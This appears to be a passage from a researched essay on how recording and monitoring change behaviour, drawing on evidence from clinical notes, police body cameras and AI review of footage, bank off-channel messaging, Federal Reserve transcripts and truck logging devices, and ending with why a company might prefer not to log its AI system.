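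Money is one reason clinicians write long notes. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, a commentary by neurologists, explains that since 1995 American doctors' pay for a visit had depended partly on how many items they documented. In Oregon, notes for visits billed at level 4 were 28% longer than notes for level 3 visits. Some of this difference is probably medical, because a more complicated patient usually justifies both a higher bill and a longer note.

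Convenience can also make notes longer. A doctor can import a full list of medications with one click, and a template can fill in normal findings for an examination that never took place. Rule and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of templated text was associated with a note about 1.6% longer. Trainees' notes were 26% longer than those of other clinicians, which might reflect anxiety, thoroughness or how hospitals teach them.

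These causes are hard to separate because they produce the same text. A doctor may record a normal heartbeat to support the bill or to guard against a lawsuit, or a template may insert the line automatically. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, began to relax its documentation rules in 2019, just after the Oregon data end. If notes became shorter in clinics where the payment rules changed but the risk of a lawsuit didn't, that would be good evidence that billing had been a major cause.

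Lawyers and insurers offer plenty of advice about notes, but it is weak evidence of what clinicians do. Davenport tells doctors to document their reasoning fully, including why they did not do something. Candello also recommends documenting reasoning, but with as little copying and pasting as possible. In a 2026 newsletter, CRICO, Candello's parent organization and the insurer of Harvard's medical institutions, warns that documentation is turning into a "defensive reflex", but does not measure the change. The newsletter's cost figures might well encourage the reflex. Among cases that closed without payment, those with documentation problems cost an average of $67,000 to defend, compared with $44,000 for those without.

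If clinicians respond to such figures by writing more, they may not serve even their own interests. The failures Candello counted were mostly missing reasons, missing findings and altered entries, and importing another page of test results fixes none of them. It may also make it harder for the next doctor to find the one sentence they need.

### When patients can read the notes

Patients can now read their electronic records too, because a federal law, the Cures Act, requires hospitals to give them timely access. Doctors might therefore write less frankly when they suspect that a patient drinks heavily or has cancer.

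*Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change*, an exploratory study, compared oncologists' notes from before and after their patients could read them. Progress notes grew by about 500 characters, or roughly five sentences, about two of which were in the section containing the doctor's assessment and plan. Letters and notes from first appointments did not change significantly in length.

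Some of the growth in progress notes may have had nothing to do with patients. In Oregon, notes grew by about 2.4% a year even after Rule and colleagues adjusted for billing level and the note writer's experience. First-appointment notes did not change, which is also weak evidence against the idea that doctors became more fearful in general, since a doctor who feared the patient's reaction would have reason to be careful from the first visit.

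Length is a poor measure of candour. An oncologist could use five extra sentences to explain a scan in plain language or to soften a blunt suspicion with qualifications. To tell which, a researcher would have to find out what the oncologists privately thought and compare it with what they wrote.

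## What did body cameras do to police officers?

Most of the evidence about hospital logs is indirect, because few hospitals kept a comparison group. But when police departments bought body cameras, several let researchers choose at random which officers would wear them. The trials mostly counted how often officers used force and how often members of the public complained about them.

Footage shows what an officer said and did but, unlike a decision log, doesn't record the officer's reasons. Those appear only in a written report, if the officer files one. Cameras can therefore change how officers behave, what they write down, or both.

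### From Rialto to Washington

The first randomized trial of police body cameras took place in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. Over the year from February 2012, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland randomly assigned 988 shifts, 489 with cameras and 499 without (*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*). All 54 of the city's frontline officers took part. On camera shifts, they had to wear a camera, record nearly every encounter and tell people they were recording.

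Officers reported using force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without them. Force was about twice as common without cameras, but 25 incidents are too few to rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, meaning no difference. A second calculation, using incidents per 1,000 contacts with the public, did find a statistically significant difference.

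Complaints fell from 24 in the year before the trial to three during it. The randomised comparison doesn't show that cameras caused the drop, since two of the three complaints came from shifts with cameras. The setting was also unusually favourable. Farrar was Rialto's police chief and ran the experiment personally, and Ariel and colleagues warned that larger forces might not get the same results.

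Larger trials were less encouraging. In 2016, Ariel's group combined the results of ten trials covering 2,122 officers in eight departments. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluated programmes, cameras had no significant effect on force overall, and the rate of assaults on officers per 1,000 arrests was 14% higher when cameras were present. *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2017) reported a trial in Washington DC with 2,224 officers, only some of whom received cameras. The effects on force and complaints were small and statistically insignificant, and the version published in 2019 reached the same conclusion.

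Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies in 2020. Of these, 26 measured use of force and 22 measured complaints, according to the College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras*. Crimbrary's *Body-Worn Cameras' Effects on Police Officer and Citizen Behavior* (2020) quotes the review as finding "substantial uncertainty" about whether cameras reduce use of force. The evidence that they reduce complaints was better. But complaints may fall because officers behave better or because people who know about the video decide a complaint isn't worth making.

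A newer review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), covered 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them on cameras. Across all the reforms, use of force was 11% lower and complaints 18% lower than in comparison groups, but neither difference was statistically significant. For force, the results were compatible with anything from a 25% fall to a 5% rise.

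### Why did the early effect fade?

The effect probably faded in part because larger follow-up studies tend to find smaller effects than a small study with a dramatic result. Ariel and colleagues also suspected that the cameras in their trial had affected officers' behaviour on shifts without them. The same officers worked with a camera on some shifts and without one on others, so they could have carried over habits they learned on camera.

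Rialto police recorded 67 uses of force in the year before the trial. At that rate, each half of the shifts would have had about 33. There were 8 on shifts with cameras and 17 on shifts without, so force roughly halved even on shifts without cameras. If cameras caused that fall too, comparing the two kinds of shift understates their effect. A trial could even find no difference between them because cameras had changed officers' behaviour equally on both.

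In *Contagious Accountability*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) found that complaints against police fell by 93% from the year before across seven trials, but there was no significant difference between shifts with cameras and shifts without them.

This explanation is plausible, but it could be used to recast almost any null result as a success. A stricter chief or a new complaints procedure would also produce a fall on both kinds of shift, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate those effects from the cameras' effect unless it includes similar cities that didn't buy any. Washington's trial reduced spillover by assigning cameras to officers instead of shifts, so nobody alternated between wearing one and not. But officers with and without cameras still met at the same incidents, and an officer without a camera may behave better when a colleague is filming.

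Another possible reason is that most trials rely on officers to report their own use of force. Ariel and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that force, especially low-level force, often goes unreported, and that the true total may be twice the official one. Suppose officers without cameras use force 100 times and report 50 of those incidents. With cameras, they use force 80 times but report 52 incidents because they know there is video. Force has fallen by a fifth, but the official figures show a slight rise. Nobody knows how often this happened in the trials, but it would push the measured effect towards zero.

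The departments also changed. Jefferys and colleagues suggest that early adopters may have differed from later ones, and that officers' discretion over when to record may have weakened the cameras' effect.

### Who presses the button

In a companion paper to their 2016 analysis, Ariel and colleagues sorted the ten trials by how closely officers had followed the rules on recording. Force was 37% lower with cameras than without in trials where officers followed the rules, but 71% higher in trials where officers assigned cameras decided for themselves when to turn them on. The two effects roughly cancelled out, which would explain why the overall result was close to zero.

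A plausible explanation for this is that recording from the first moment warns everyone present, including the officer, before anyone has lost their temper. Switching the camera on halfway through an argument may provoke the other person, and an officer who does so may already have decided that the encounter will end badly.

But this result deserves much less confidence than the trials it came from, because the researchers randomly assigned which shifts had cameras, not which departments followed the rules. A department whose officers record when told to probably also has closer supervision and better training, which might be why cameras work there. With only ten trials divided into groups, a couple of unusual departments could also account for much of the difference. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to randomly assign precincts to a strict or a loose recording rule.

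Such comparisons are easy to misread, as Jefferys and colleagues' review illustrates. The reforms reduced force and complaints by 31% in the two studies where taking part was voluntary and by almost nothing in the ten where it was compulsory, but the two estimates did not differ significantly. Even if voluntary participation did help, that would not necessarily contradict the earlier lesson from the ten trials, because agreeing to join a programme is different from deciding when to record.

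Lum and colleagues cautiously suggested that limiting officers' discretion over recording may reduce their use of force. AI operators would have similar discretion if they could switch off their logs. Even if the 37% and 71% figures turn out to be wrong, there is good reason to distrust such logs, because the operators can choose which events an investigator sees.

### More reports of bad stops

The clearest evidence about records comes from New York. In 2013 a federal court found that the city's police were stopping and frisking people unconstitutionally. It appointed a monitor and ordered the police to test body cameras. Officers were supposed to file a report each time they stopped somebody, but the monitor had reason to think that many did not.

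According to the monitor's *12th Report*, researchers matched the 40 precincts with the most complaints into 20 pairs and randomly chose the precincts where officers would wear cameras. Assigning whole precincts reduces the leakage between groups that occurred in the Rialto study, since officers mostly work with colleagues in the same group.

*Body-worn Cameras, Lawful Police Stops, and NYPD Officer Compliance* (Braga, MacDonald and McCabe, 2022) found that officers with cameras received 21% fewer complaints and filed nearly 39% more stop reports. The stops they reported were less likely to end in an arrest or a summons and more likely to involve members of minorities. Reviewers were also more likely to find an unconstitutional stop, frisk or search in these officers' reports.

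*Police body cameras cited as ‘powerful tool’ against stop-and-frisk abuses* (2020) reports that Peter Zimroth, then the monitor, attributed the increase in reported stops to better reporting rather than worse policing. He thought officers were more willing to do the paperwork when they knew that video existed. The details support this view. An officer gains little by failing to report a stop that leads to an arrest, because the arrest leaves other records, so the easiest stops to leave out are those that find nothing and have no good legal basis.

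If Zimroth was right and the number of stops did not change, the result gives a rough estimate of how many stops officers without cameras failed to report. Officers with cameras filed about 139 reports for every 100 filed by officers without them. If officers with cameras reported every stop, those without them left out 39 of every 139, or about 28%. If officers with cameras also left some out, the true figure was higher.

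Better reporting can also make conduct look worse. Suppose reviewers judge 90 of the original 100 stops lawful, and 24 of the 39 newly reported ones. The lawful share falls from 90% to 82%, even though officers treat people the same way as before. CrimeSolutions rates the New York programme "Ineffective", partly because stops and frisks were less likely to be lawful. That may be a fair judgement of whether cameras improved policing, but a department that used the same figures to decide whether to keep its cameras might remove them because they had improved reporting.

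Later research suggests that cameras can improve officers' conduct more in some settings. A 2024 study by Braga, MacDonald and McCabe found less force, fewer complaints and less excessive enforcement after officers who patrol New York's public housing got cameras, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Policy Lab. The study was not randomized, so other changes in public housing may explain some of the difference.

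### Did officers stop doing things?

Police unions and some researchers have worried that cameras would have a chilling effect, meaning officers would stop approaching people unless they were responding to a call.

The evidence is mixed, but on the whole it doesn't show that body cameras made officers less active. Lum and colleagues found no consistent effect on arrests or on work that officers start on their own initiative. Their review also combined five studies of pedestrian stops and found no significant change, according to CrimeSolutions. In a Las Vegas trial of over 400 officers, published by CNA, those with cameras made more arrests and issued more citations.

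Phoenix is the main exception. CrimeSolutions reports that officers with cameras there initiated fewer contacts and received fewer complaints, but used more force, and the results for arrests were mixed. One possible explanation is that officers skipped the easy encounters, and the ones they couldn't avoid were more violent on average, but the trial alone can't confirm this.

*Police body worn cameras Phoenix Arizona* explains that Huff, Katz and Hedberg examined the effect of being assigned a camera separately from the effect of switching it on. Random assignment makes only the first comparison fair, because officers may switch cameras on mainly when they expect trouble or an arrest.

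Stops are a weak test of passivity because, as New York showed, officers don't report all of them and may report more when they wear cameras. If officers made 200 stops and reported 100 before getting cameras, then made 150 and reported 139 afterward, stops would have fallen by a quarter while reports rose by 39%. New York's figures can't entirely rule out something like this. Arrests and citations are better measures, since both create paperwork outside the officer's control, and they show little sign of officers withdrawing.

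Even a real fall in activity would not necessarily be a loss. If officers made fewer stops because they no longer made unlawful ones, this would be what the court in New York wanted. A researcher would need to show that lawful stops had also become rarer before calling the fall a chilling effect.

### Who watches the footage?

A camera can deter misconduct only if officers believe someone may watch the recording, though usually nobody watches it. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) describes a year-long London trial in which 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totalling 12,212 hours. One person watching for eight hours a day would need more than six working years to get through them. Officers said prosecutors and investigators often couldn't view the footage. Even so, camera-wearing teams received 33% fewer allegations per officer, so the possibility of review may do some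 good by itself.

Footage can also change other people's decisions, even if officers behave no differently. Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Learning About Police Bias*, studied North Carolina, where police forces introduced cameras between 2014 and 2019. Incarceration rates for Black people fell by 10.5%. Prosecutors normally rely on the officer's written account of a crime, which may be biased, and video lets them check it.

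AI has made it possible to review nearly all body-camera footage. In *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) used speech recognition to transcribe New York footage and trained models to recognize language typical of a stop that requires reasonable suspicion. They concluded that wider use of the models would probably uncover large numbers of unreported stops. The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* reports that reviewers could find over half of the undocumented stops by watching 25% of the footage, whereas a random sample of the same size would be expected to contain only about a quarter of them.

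Voigt and colleagues also checked how officers asked permission to search people. The police manual's wording for these requests includes the words "search" and "consent" and a question confirming that the person agrees, but all three appeared in only 3.2% of these encounters. The officers were wearing cameras and could have known the rule, so recording alone evidently doesn't make officers follow rules when nobody checks.

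Several departments have tried using software to check the recordings. The best-known product, Truleo, transcribes body-camera audio and scores how professionally officers speak. Because all the officers in trials of such tools already have cameras, researchers can test what happens when a person or a program visibly acts on the record, as with the warning email in the hospital snooping trial.

Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026), in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, ran randomized trials in two large American police departments and called the findings "mixed but positive". In a department under a consent decree (a court-enforced reform agreement), substandard conduct became significantly less common. In the other, which had no outside oversight, officers had more encounters rated highly professional. Because these improvements were at opposite ends of the scale, it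 is hard to say what another department should expect.

*AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports a smaller trial in Arizona that found less evidence of an effect. The trial randomly assigned officers in two departments to use Truleo or not for six months. Officers who used it were more likely to receive high professionalism scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one of the departments, Apache Junction. Some analyses that pooled both departments also showed less force, but these results were sensitive to corrections for the number of comparisons.

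The fall in force is more interesting than the scores, because an officer can raise a score without treating anyone better. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reports Adams's observation that Truleo gives credit for professionalism when an officer uses more than 25 words to explain something, and that some officers had learned to play to the software. Truleo's co-founder, Anthony Tassone, says the product works best when officers can see how it assesses them. That is probably true, since people can't respond to feedback they never receive, but it also lets officers learn how to game the scores. If a trial measures success with those same scores, researchers can't easily distinguish gaming from real improvement.

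Good results haven't always kept the software in use. In Aurora, Colorado, profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. By the time the results came out, the city had let its $250,000 contract lapse. Seattle's department stopped using Truleo amid a dispute over whether it should have negotiated with the police union first. It had not resumed by September 2024, although the city council had set money aside. A legal evaluation, *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, recommends independent tests of the claimed benefits and approval by elected officials before a department uses such a system.

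The tools can also be wrong about what happened. Because Truleo works from a transcript, it may miss an officer who politely explains an arrest while twisting someone's arm. Software that analyses the video could in principle catch this, but it is not yet reliable. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one case in four, models failed to identify basic details such as whether an officer had drawn a gun. Mustafa and Husain tested four systems on 27 British recordings. The system that did best on most measures attributed 27.7% of the utterances to the wrong speaker, and the footage did not support 13.6% of the events it reported. The recordings were mostly dramatic incidents published by news outlets, so error rates on routine patrols could be quite different. But a department that disciplined officers based on such output would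 sometimes punish them for what someone else said.

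## Does recorded behaviour move elsewhere? Traders, central bankers and truck drivers

Displacement is easier in office work than in policing. A banker who doesn't want a conversation on file can use a personal phone, while a police officer can leave a camera off but can't easily move a street stop somewhere else. Displacement is also hard to measure, because researchers need to see the unrecorded activity as well. Suppose a bank's archive shows 100 fewer messages a week about deals, while staff send 60 more on their own phones. At most 60 messages have moved, and at least 40 have stopped. Someone with only the archive sees a fall of 100 and could easily credit the bank with a much bigger change than it achieved.

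### What banks record

British banks must take "all reasonable steps" to record calls and keep copies of electronic messages about regulated business, such as arranging a trade. HSF Kramer's *Has off-channel gone off the boil?* quotes a second rule that requires them to try to stop staff from doing such business on private equipment the bank can't record. American brokers must keep all communications relating to their "business as such". According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, that phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and nobody has ever defined it.

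Trading systems separately log every order, including changes and cancellations. In the United States, the consolidated audit trail pools this information across exchanges. Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool* reports that in August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator, was considering scrapping the system in its present form and overseeing trading directly.

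No compliance department could read all this, so software picks out what looks suspicious. Some alerts are based on patterns in orders. In "spoofing", for example, a trader places a large buy order, intending to cancel it. Other traders take the order as a sign of demand, and the price rises. The trader then sells at the higher price and cancels the large order. Software can flag every case in which a trader cancels a large order seconds after their smaller order on the opposite side goes through.

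Other alerts search messages for words and phrases on a list, and a person checks the results. *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes banks adding terms that suggest "channel hopping", or switching from a recorded channel to an unrecorded one. A phrase such as "call my mobile" might count. The banks' lists also covered emojis, and some of their software could check voice notes. Two banks instead compared how much colleagues in similar jobs used the approved apps. If nine traders on a desk each send 200 recorded messages a day and the tenth sends 20, the tenth may be using WhatsApp, or may just prefer talking to messaging.

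Recorded chats have exposed serious misconduct, though only after years. Many currency deals use a benchmark rate, which in the late 2000s came from trades in a one-minute window around 4 p.m. in London. Traders at rival banks told each other in online chat rooms which orders their clients had placed for that window, and some coordinated their own trades to move the rate in their favour. In November 2014 the FCA fined five banks about £1.1 billion, relying heavily on the chats. The following year, four banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate currency prices. The chats did not always lead to convictions, and in 2018 a New York jury acquitted three traders who had shared one of the chat rooms.

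The traders had typed these messages on systems that kept a copy, and some carried on for years. The logs were a weak deterrent when nobody visibly read them, as with the hospital staff who kept opening patient records until someone emailed them. After the scandal, several banks banned chat rooms shared with competitors. Traders in London and New York had also learned that chat logs could be used against them in court. This probably made some of them more honest and others more careful about where they typed.

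### Messages on personal phones

Regulators call business messages on unapproved apps or devices "off-channel". In late 2021 the SEC began fining firms for failing to keep these messages, whatever they contained. In September 2022 it fined fifteen brokers a total of $1.1 billion, as Stephenson Harwood's *FCA publishes review of off-channel communications* recounts. Another 26 firms agreed in August 2024 to pay more than $390 million. FX News Group's *SEC fines 26 broker-dealers and investment advisers more than $390M* reports that each of those investigations found that the practice was widespread and long-standing and that supervisors and senior managers took part.

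The SEC (2026) counts 95 such actions since its 2022 financial year, with $2.3 billion in penalties. But under Paul Atkins, the chairman President Trump appointed, it now considers the cases a misreading of the law and a waste of resources, and says they identified no direct harm to investors. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* gives the regulators' argument that off-channel messages are often impossible to recover and that losing them can impede investigations. If that is right, the lack of identified harm is weak evidence that there was none, because the messages that might have shown it were missing.

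The SEC also plans to change the rules. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC's agenda listed two record-keeping proposals for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Sidley notes that the SEC labels both "deregulatory". Firms may therefore have to keep fewer messages, and off-channel violations would then fall even if nobody changed how they talked.

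The fines are good evidence that a lot of business took place on unrecorded channels, but it's hard to tell from them how much moved there because other channels were recorded. Some of these bankers would have texted from their own phones anyway, because their clients use WhatsApp or the approved app is slow. Office workers use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved for similar reasons.

The size of a fine isn't a good measure of unrecorded messaging either, since it depends on the firm, its cooperation and the policy of whoever runs the regulator. In its last days under Gary Gensler, Atkins's predecessor, the SEC fined 12 firms a combined $63.1 million, according to GRIP, a compliance publication. A sharp fall in fines after that would be evidence of the SEC's priorities, but almost no evidence of how bankers use their phones. A useful estimate would need a random sample of staff,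 some idea of what they would have written without recording, and access to their private messages, which few bankers would agree to give.

Even so, Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the fines led firms to put more effort into keeping records. That is plausible, but more effort by compliance departments doesn't show that employees sent fewer private messages.

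The British figures come from the banks themselves. The FCA asked eleven wholesale banks how often staff had broken internal policies on off-channel messages in the previous twelve months. Three small banks reported no breaches. The other eight reported 178 in total, including 131 at three large banks. Some of the 178 broke only the bank's own policy and not the FCA's rules, which don't cover messages about, say, the time of a meeting.

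| Grade | Breaches |
|---|---|
| Director or above | 67 |
| Vice president, a middle rank in banking | 32 |
| More junior staff | about 64 |
| No defined grade, such as contractors | about 15 |

The first figure comes from the 2025 *Regulatory Update* by NICE Actimize, which sells surveillance software, and the second comes from HSF Kramer. The last two follow from the FCA's statement that directors and above accounted for 41% of breaches, a share that excludes people without a grade.

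The FCA did not publish staff numbers by grade, so the figures don't establish whether senior staff break the policy more often than others. If directors and above make up 20% of a bank's staff and commit 41% of its breaches, they commit nearly three times as many per head as everyone else, but the rates are the same if they make up 41% of the staff. The figures do show that breaches aren't confined to juniors who haven't read the policy, and juniors are likely to copy a director who texts clients from a personal phone.

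The total is an even weaker guide to the true number of off-channel messages. The FCA relied on what the banks had found and did not inspect anyone's phone. It warned that a high count may mean a bank is good at detecting breaches, and that a low one doesn't mean its controls work. For example, a bank that catches 40 breaches out of 50 looks worse than one that catches 5 out of 500. The worst conversations are probably also the hardest to find. *FCA Survey finds 178 WhatsApp policy breaches* (Hampshire, 2025) quotes the FCA's markets director, Simon Walls, as saying that people having "the most nefarious conversations" will actively avoid monitored channels.

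Some displacement is easier to prevent. The FCA found that poor service from recording companies can discourage staff from using recorded channels, and that one transcription service was largely inaccurate. Banks responded by approving more apps and setting up helplines. They also listed penalties up to dismissal, but the FCA found no evidence that any bank had imposed the most severe ones.

### Fewer suspected cases, larger profits

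To find out whether surveillance reduces insider trading, Aitken, Cumming and Zhan (2015), in *Exchange trading rules, surveillance and suspected insider trading*, compared 22 stock exchanges between January 2003 and June 2011. They scored each exchange on how specific its trading rules were and took its surveillance into account. Exchanges with more detailed rules and surveillance had significantly fewer suspected cases, but Flanagan (2014), in *Surveillance Rules May Exacerbate Crime*, reports that the profit per case was higher.

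Flanagan's headline overstates the result. Suppose ten people trade on inside information, eight making $10,000 each and two making $100,000 each. The average profit is $28,000. If surveillance deters six of the smaller offenders, the average among the remaining four rises to $55,000, even though total profits fall from $280,000 to $220,000 and nobody makes more than before. The average would also rise if offenders decided that only a large profit was worth the risk, or if they saved their information for fewer and bigger trades. Those would be real changes in behaviour, but the average alone doesn't distinguish them from smaller offenders dropping out.

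The cases are also only suspected. Surveillance software can detect that someone bought shares just before a takeover announcement, but not what they knew. If insiders learned to spread their purchases over several weeks, the number of suspected cases would fall without any fall in insider trading. An exchange that tightens its rules may also be improving its staff and penalties, so it is hard to say how much of the change is due to surveillance. The study is some evidence that surveillance deters some people, but it doesn't establish where the others went.

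### The tapes the Federal Reserve kept

Researchers know much more about the central bankers on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, because they can read what members said before the members knew anyone was keeping transcripts. When no seat is vacant, the committee's 19 members are the seven governors based in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but only after typing out nearly every word and filing the transcript.

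Most members learned this in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could reasonably assume it would publish new ones too. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

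*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) tested this by comparing meetings in the four years before and after the discovery. Prat had earlier built the model in which experts hide their own opinions when a manager can see their decisions. The three economists looked separately at two parts of each meeting. In the first, members described the state of the economy, usually from material they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, they discussed what to do about interest rates, and Greenspan normally opened with a proposal.

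Hansen and colleagues counted the words, statements, questions and numbers in each member's speech. They also used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as words about inflation or trade, and estimates how much of each speech belongs to each group. They chose 40 groups. Another researcher had already read the transcripts and noted 1,205 times when a member agreed or disagreed with Greenspan's proposal. Hansen's team used these notes to work out which topics went with disagreement, and then estimated how likely each member was to be dissenting in any given meeting.

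After the discovery, the average member spoke 30% more words in the interest-rate discussion but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also used 45% more numbers in that discussion and 53% more in the discussion of the economy. The meetings had apparently become more like a series of prepared speeches. *The effect of “sunshine” on policy deliberation*, by Woolley and Gardner, examined the same episode and noted fewer speakers per 100 words of transcript.

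This comparison can't show that the transcripts caused the change. The economy was different after 1993, and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore used the same approach as the study of Florida malpractice claims, comparing the change among newer members with that among more experienced ones. Everyone at a meeting faced the same economy and the same editing, but newcomers had more of a reputation to build and should have reacted more strongly to the transcripts.

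In the discussion of the economy, a newcomer's use of numbers rose by about four per meeting, roughly half the earlier average, relative to a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system. Newcomers also raised topics that their colleagues didn't. Hansen and co-authors take this as evidence that newcomers prepared more thoroughly.

In the interest-rate discussion, newcomers became more cautious. Relative to the same experienced colleague, their statements fell by about a third of the earlier average and their questions by about half. They kept to fewer topics, and their estimated chance of not dissenting from Greenspan rose by 3.5%. The contrast between the two discussions broadly fits Lerner and Tetlock's review. Members prepared for the first discussion without knowing what others would say, but in the second they had just heard the most powerful person in the room state a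 view. The fit isn't exact, because the new audience was the public, not Greenspan.

The evidence for better preparation is weaker than it first looks. As a check, Hansen and colleagues reran their analysis on earlier meetings as if the discovery had happened in October 1990. Most of the effects disappeared, as they should have, but the estimated effect on newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy was almost as large as the real one. It was not statistically significant, and they attribute it to chance. A second measure, the share of time spent on topics about data, supports their interpretation. Relative to experienced colleagues, newcomers' share rose by 24.3% after the real discovery and fell by 17.5% after the imaginary one, though the fall was not statistically significant. Newcomers may still have been starting to use more numbers before the real discovery.

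Hansen and colleagues also measured how much members influenced one another. Their measure, which resembles the method Google developed to rank web pages, gives a member a high score if colleagues, especially influential ones, later take up the same topics. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan. The economists conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. That may be true of how useful the newcomers' speeches were to the committee, but the study did not test whether the committee set interest rates better.

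Meeting transcripts also leave out what members said in private. The economist Calomiris (2020) argues that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and cites their votes as evidence. Governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993, when regional presidents dissented 72 times. The regional presidents work in twelve different cities, while governors work in the same buildings as the chairman and can settle an argument in the corridor. Laurence Meyer, a governor in the 1990s, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

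This fits displacement, but nobody counted the private conversations before or after 1993, so we don't know whether they became more common. Governors might have dissented less only because Greenspan's authority had grown. When Hansen and colleagues left out every governor except Greenspan, their main results became stronger. Private talks in Washington therefore probably don't explain the changes they found, though the talks may still have increased.

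### The clock in the truck

Truck drivers can take risks in more than one way, even though they can't move their work to a private channel. American rules generally limit them to 11 hours of driving in a shift, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, and could easily write down 11 after driving for 12. From December 2017 most had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. Strict enforcement began in April 2018. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

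*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used data from about four million roadside inspections to study how truck drivers responded to federally mandated monitoring devices. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, drivers complied much better with the limit on hours, but many seem to have driven faster to cover more miles in the time they had. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes rose by 11.6% among drivers who owned and ran a single truck, and by 9% among companies with two to 20 trucks. Inspectors found more unsafe driving at companies of every size, with larger increases at the small and medium-sized ones that had not used the devices before.

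That last comparison makes it more likely that the devices were responsible, since a general change in traffic or weather should have equally affected companies that already had them. The evidence on crashes is less certain than the evidence on hours and speeding, because crashes are rare for any one company and small firms may have been taking on more freight at the time. Balthrop said only that the rule "did not immediately achieve its goal". FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government could not confirm whether the rule had improved safety.

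The multitask model predicts this kind of shift. Suppose a driver who is paid by the mile used to cover 660 miles by driving for 12 hours at an average of 55 miles an hour and writing down only 11 hours. With the device, the driver has to stop after 11 hours and can match the old pay only by averaging 60. At that speed the truck carries about 19% more energy into a collision, because energy rises with the square of speed. The driver is also less tired after driving an hour less, so the total risk could rise or fall. The device measures hours accurately, but road safety also depends on how fast and how patiently people drive, which the hours limit does not control.

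Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a term from criminology for offenders who respond to enforcement by committing a different offence. Their study comes closer to measuring displacement than the bank fines do, because inspectors could observe both the behaviour the device was meant to stop and some of what replaced it. The model also suggests that paying drivers by the hour, including for time spent waiting at a warehouse, would give them much less reason to speed when their permitted hours are running out.

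Some owners may also have avoided the device. Trucks with engines from before 2000 are exempt, and Spot's *Effects of the ELD Mandate*, a freight company's blog post about the study, asks whether the rule led some companies to use older vehicles. If so, those trucks would lack two decades of safety improvements.

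## Why might a company prefer not to keep a log?

Traders and truck drivers were responding to records that someone else required, but a company can often choose not to log its own AI system. Its managers may decide against a log even if they expect it to reduce mistakes, because they also expect it to help people who sue the company.

### Fewer errors, higher costs

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues that making a company liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from monitoring them. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains why. Monitoring lowers the company's expected penalties by deterring some misconduct, but raises them by making the remaining misconduct easier to detect and prove. If the second effect is larger, a company that only wants to minimize its costs won't monitor.

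If a securities firm records its brokers' phone calls to prevent fraud, the recordings can also become evidence against the firm. The government used the trading firm Princeton Newport's own trading records to identify a suspect employee, and later used its documents and tapes of traders' calls as evidence against it. American companies can't withhold such records by invoking the right against self-incrimination.

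The same reasoning applies to decision logs. Suppose the health insurer's claims reviewers make 20 harmful errors a year, and each costs a patient $100,000. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Policy | Harmful errors | Chance that an error leads to a successful claim | Expected cost to the insurer | Total harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 20 | 10% | $200,000 | $2 million |
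| Log | 12 | 30% | $360,000 | $1.2 million |
| No log, and courts count its absence against the insurer | 20 | 40% | $800,000 | $2 million |

The log prevents $800,000 of harm to patients but costs the insurer an extra $160,000, so an insurer that considers only its own costs will leave the log off. Higher damages would only strengthen this incentive. If courts doubled every award, the insurer would expect to pay $400,000 without the log and $720,000 with it. The same is true in Arlen and Kraakman's example, where five offences with a one-in-five chance of detection cost a company one fine on average, and three offences with a one-in-two chance cost it one and a half, whatever the size of the fine.

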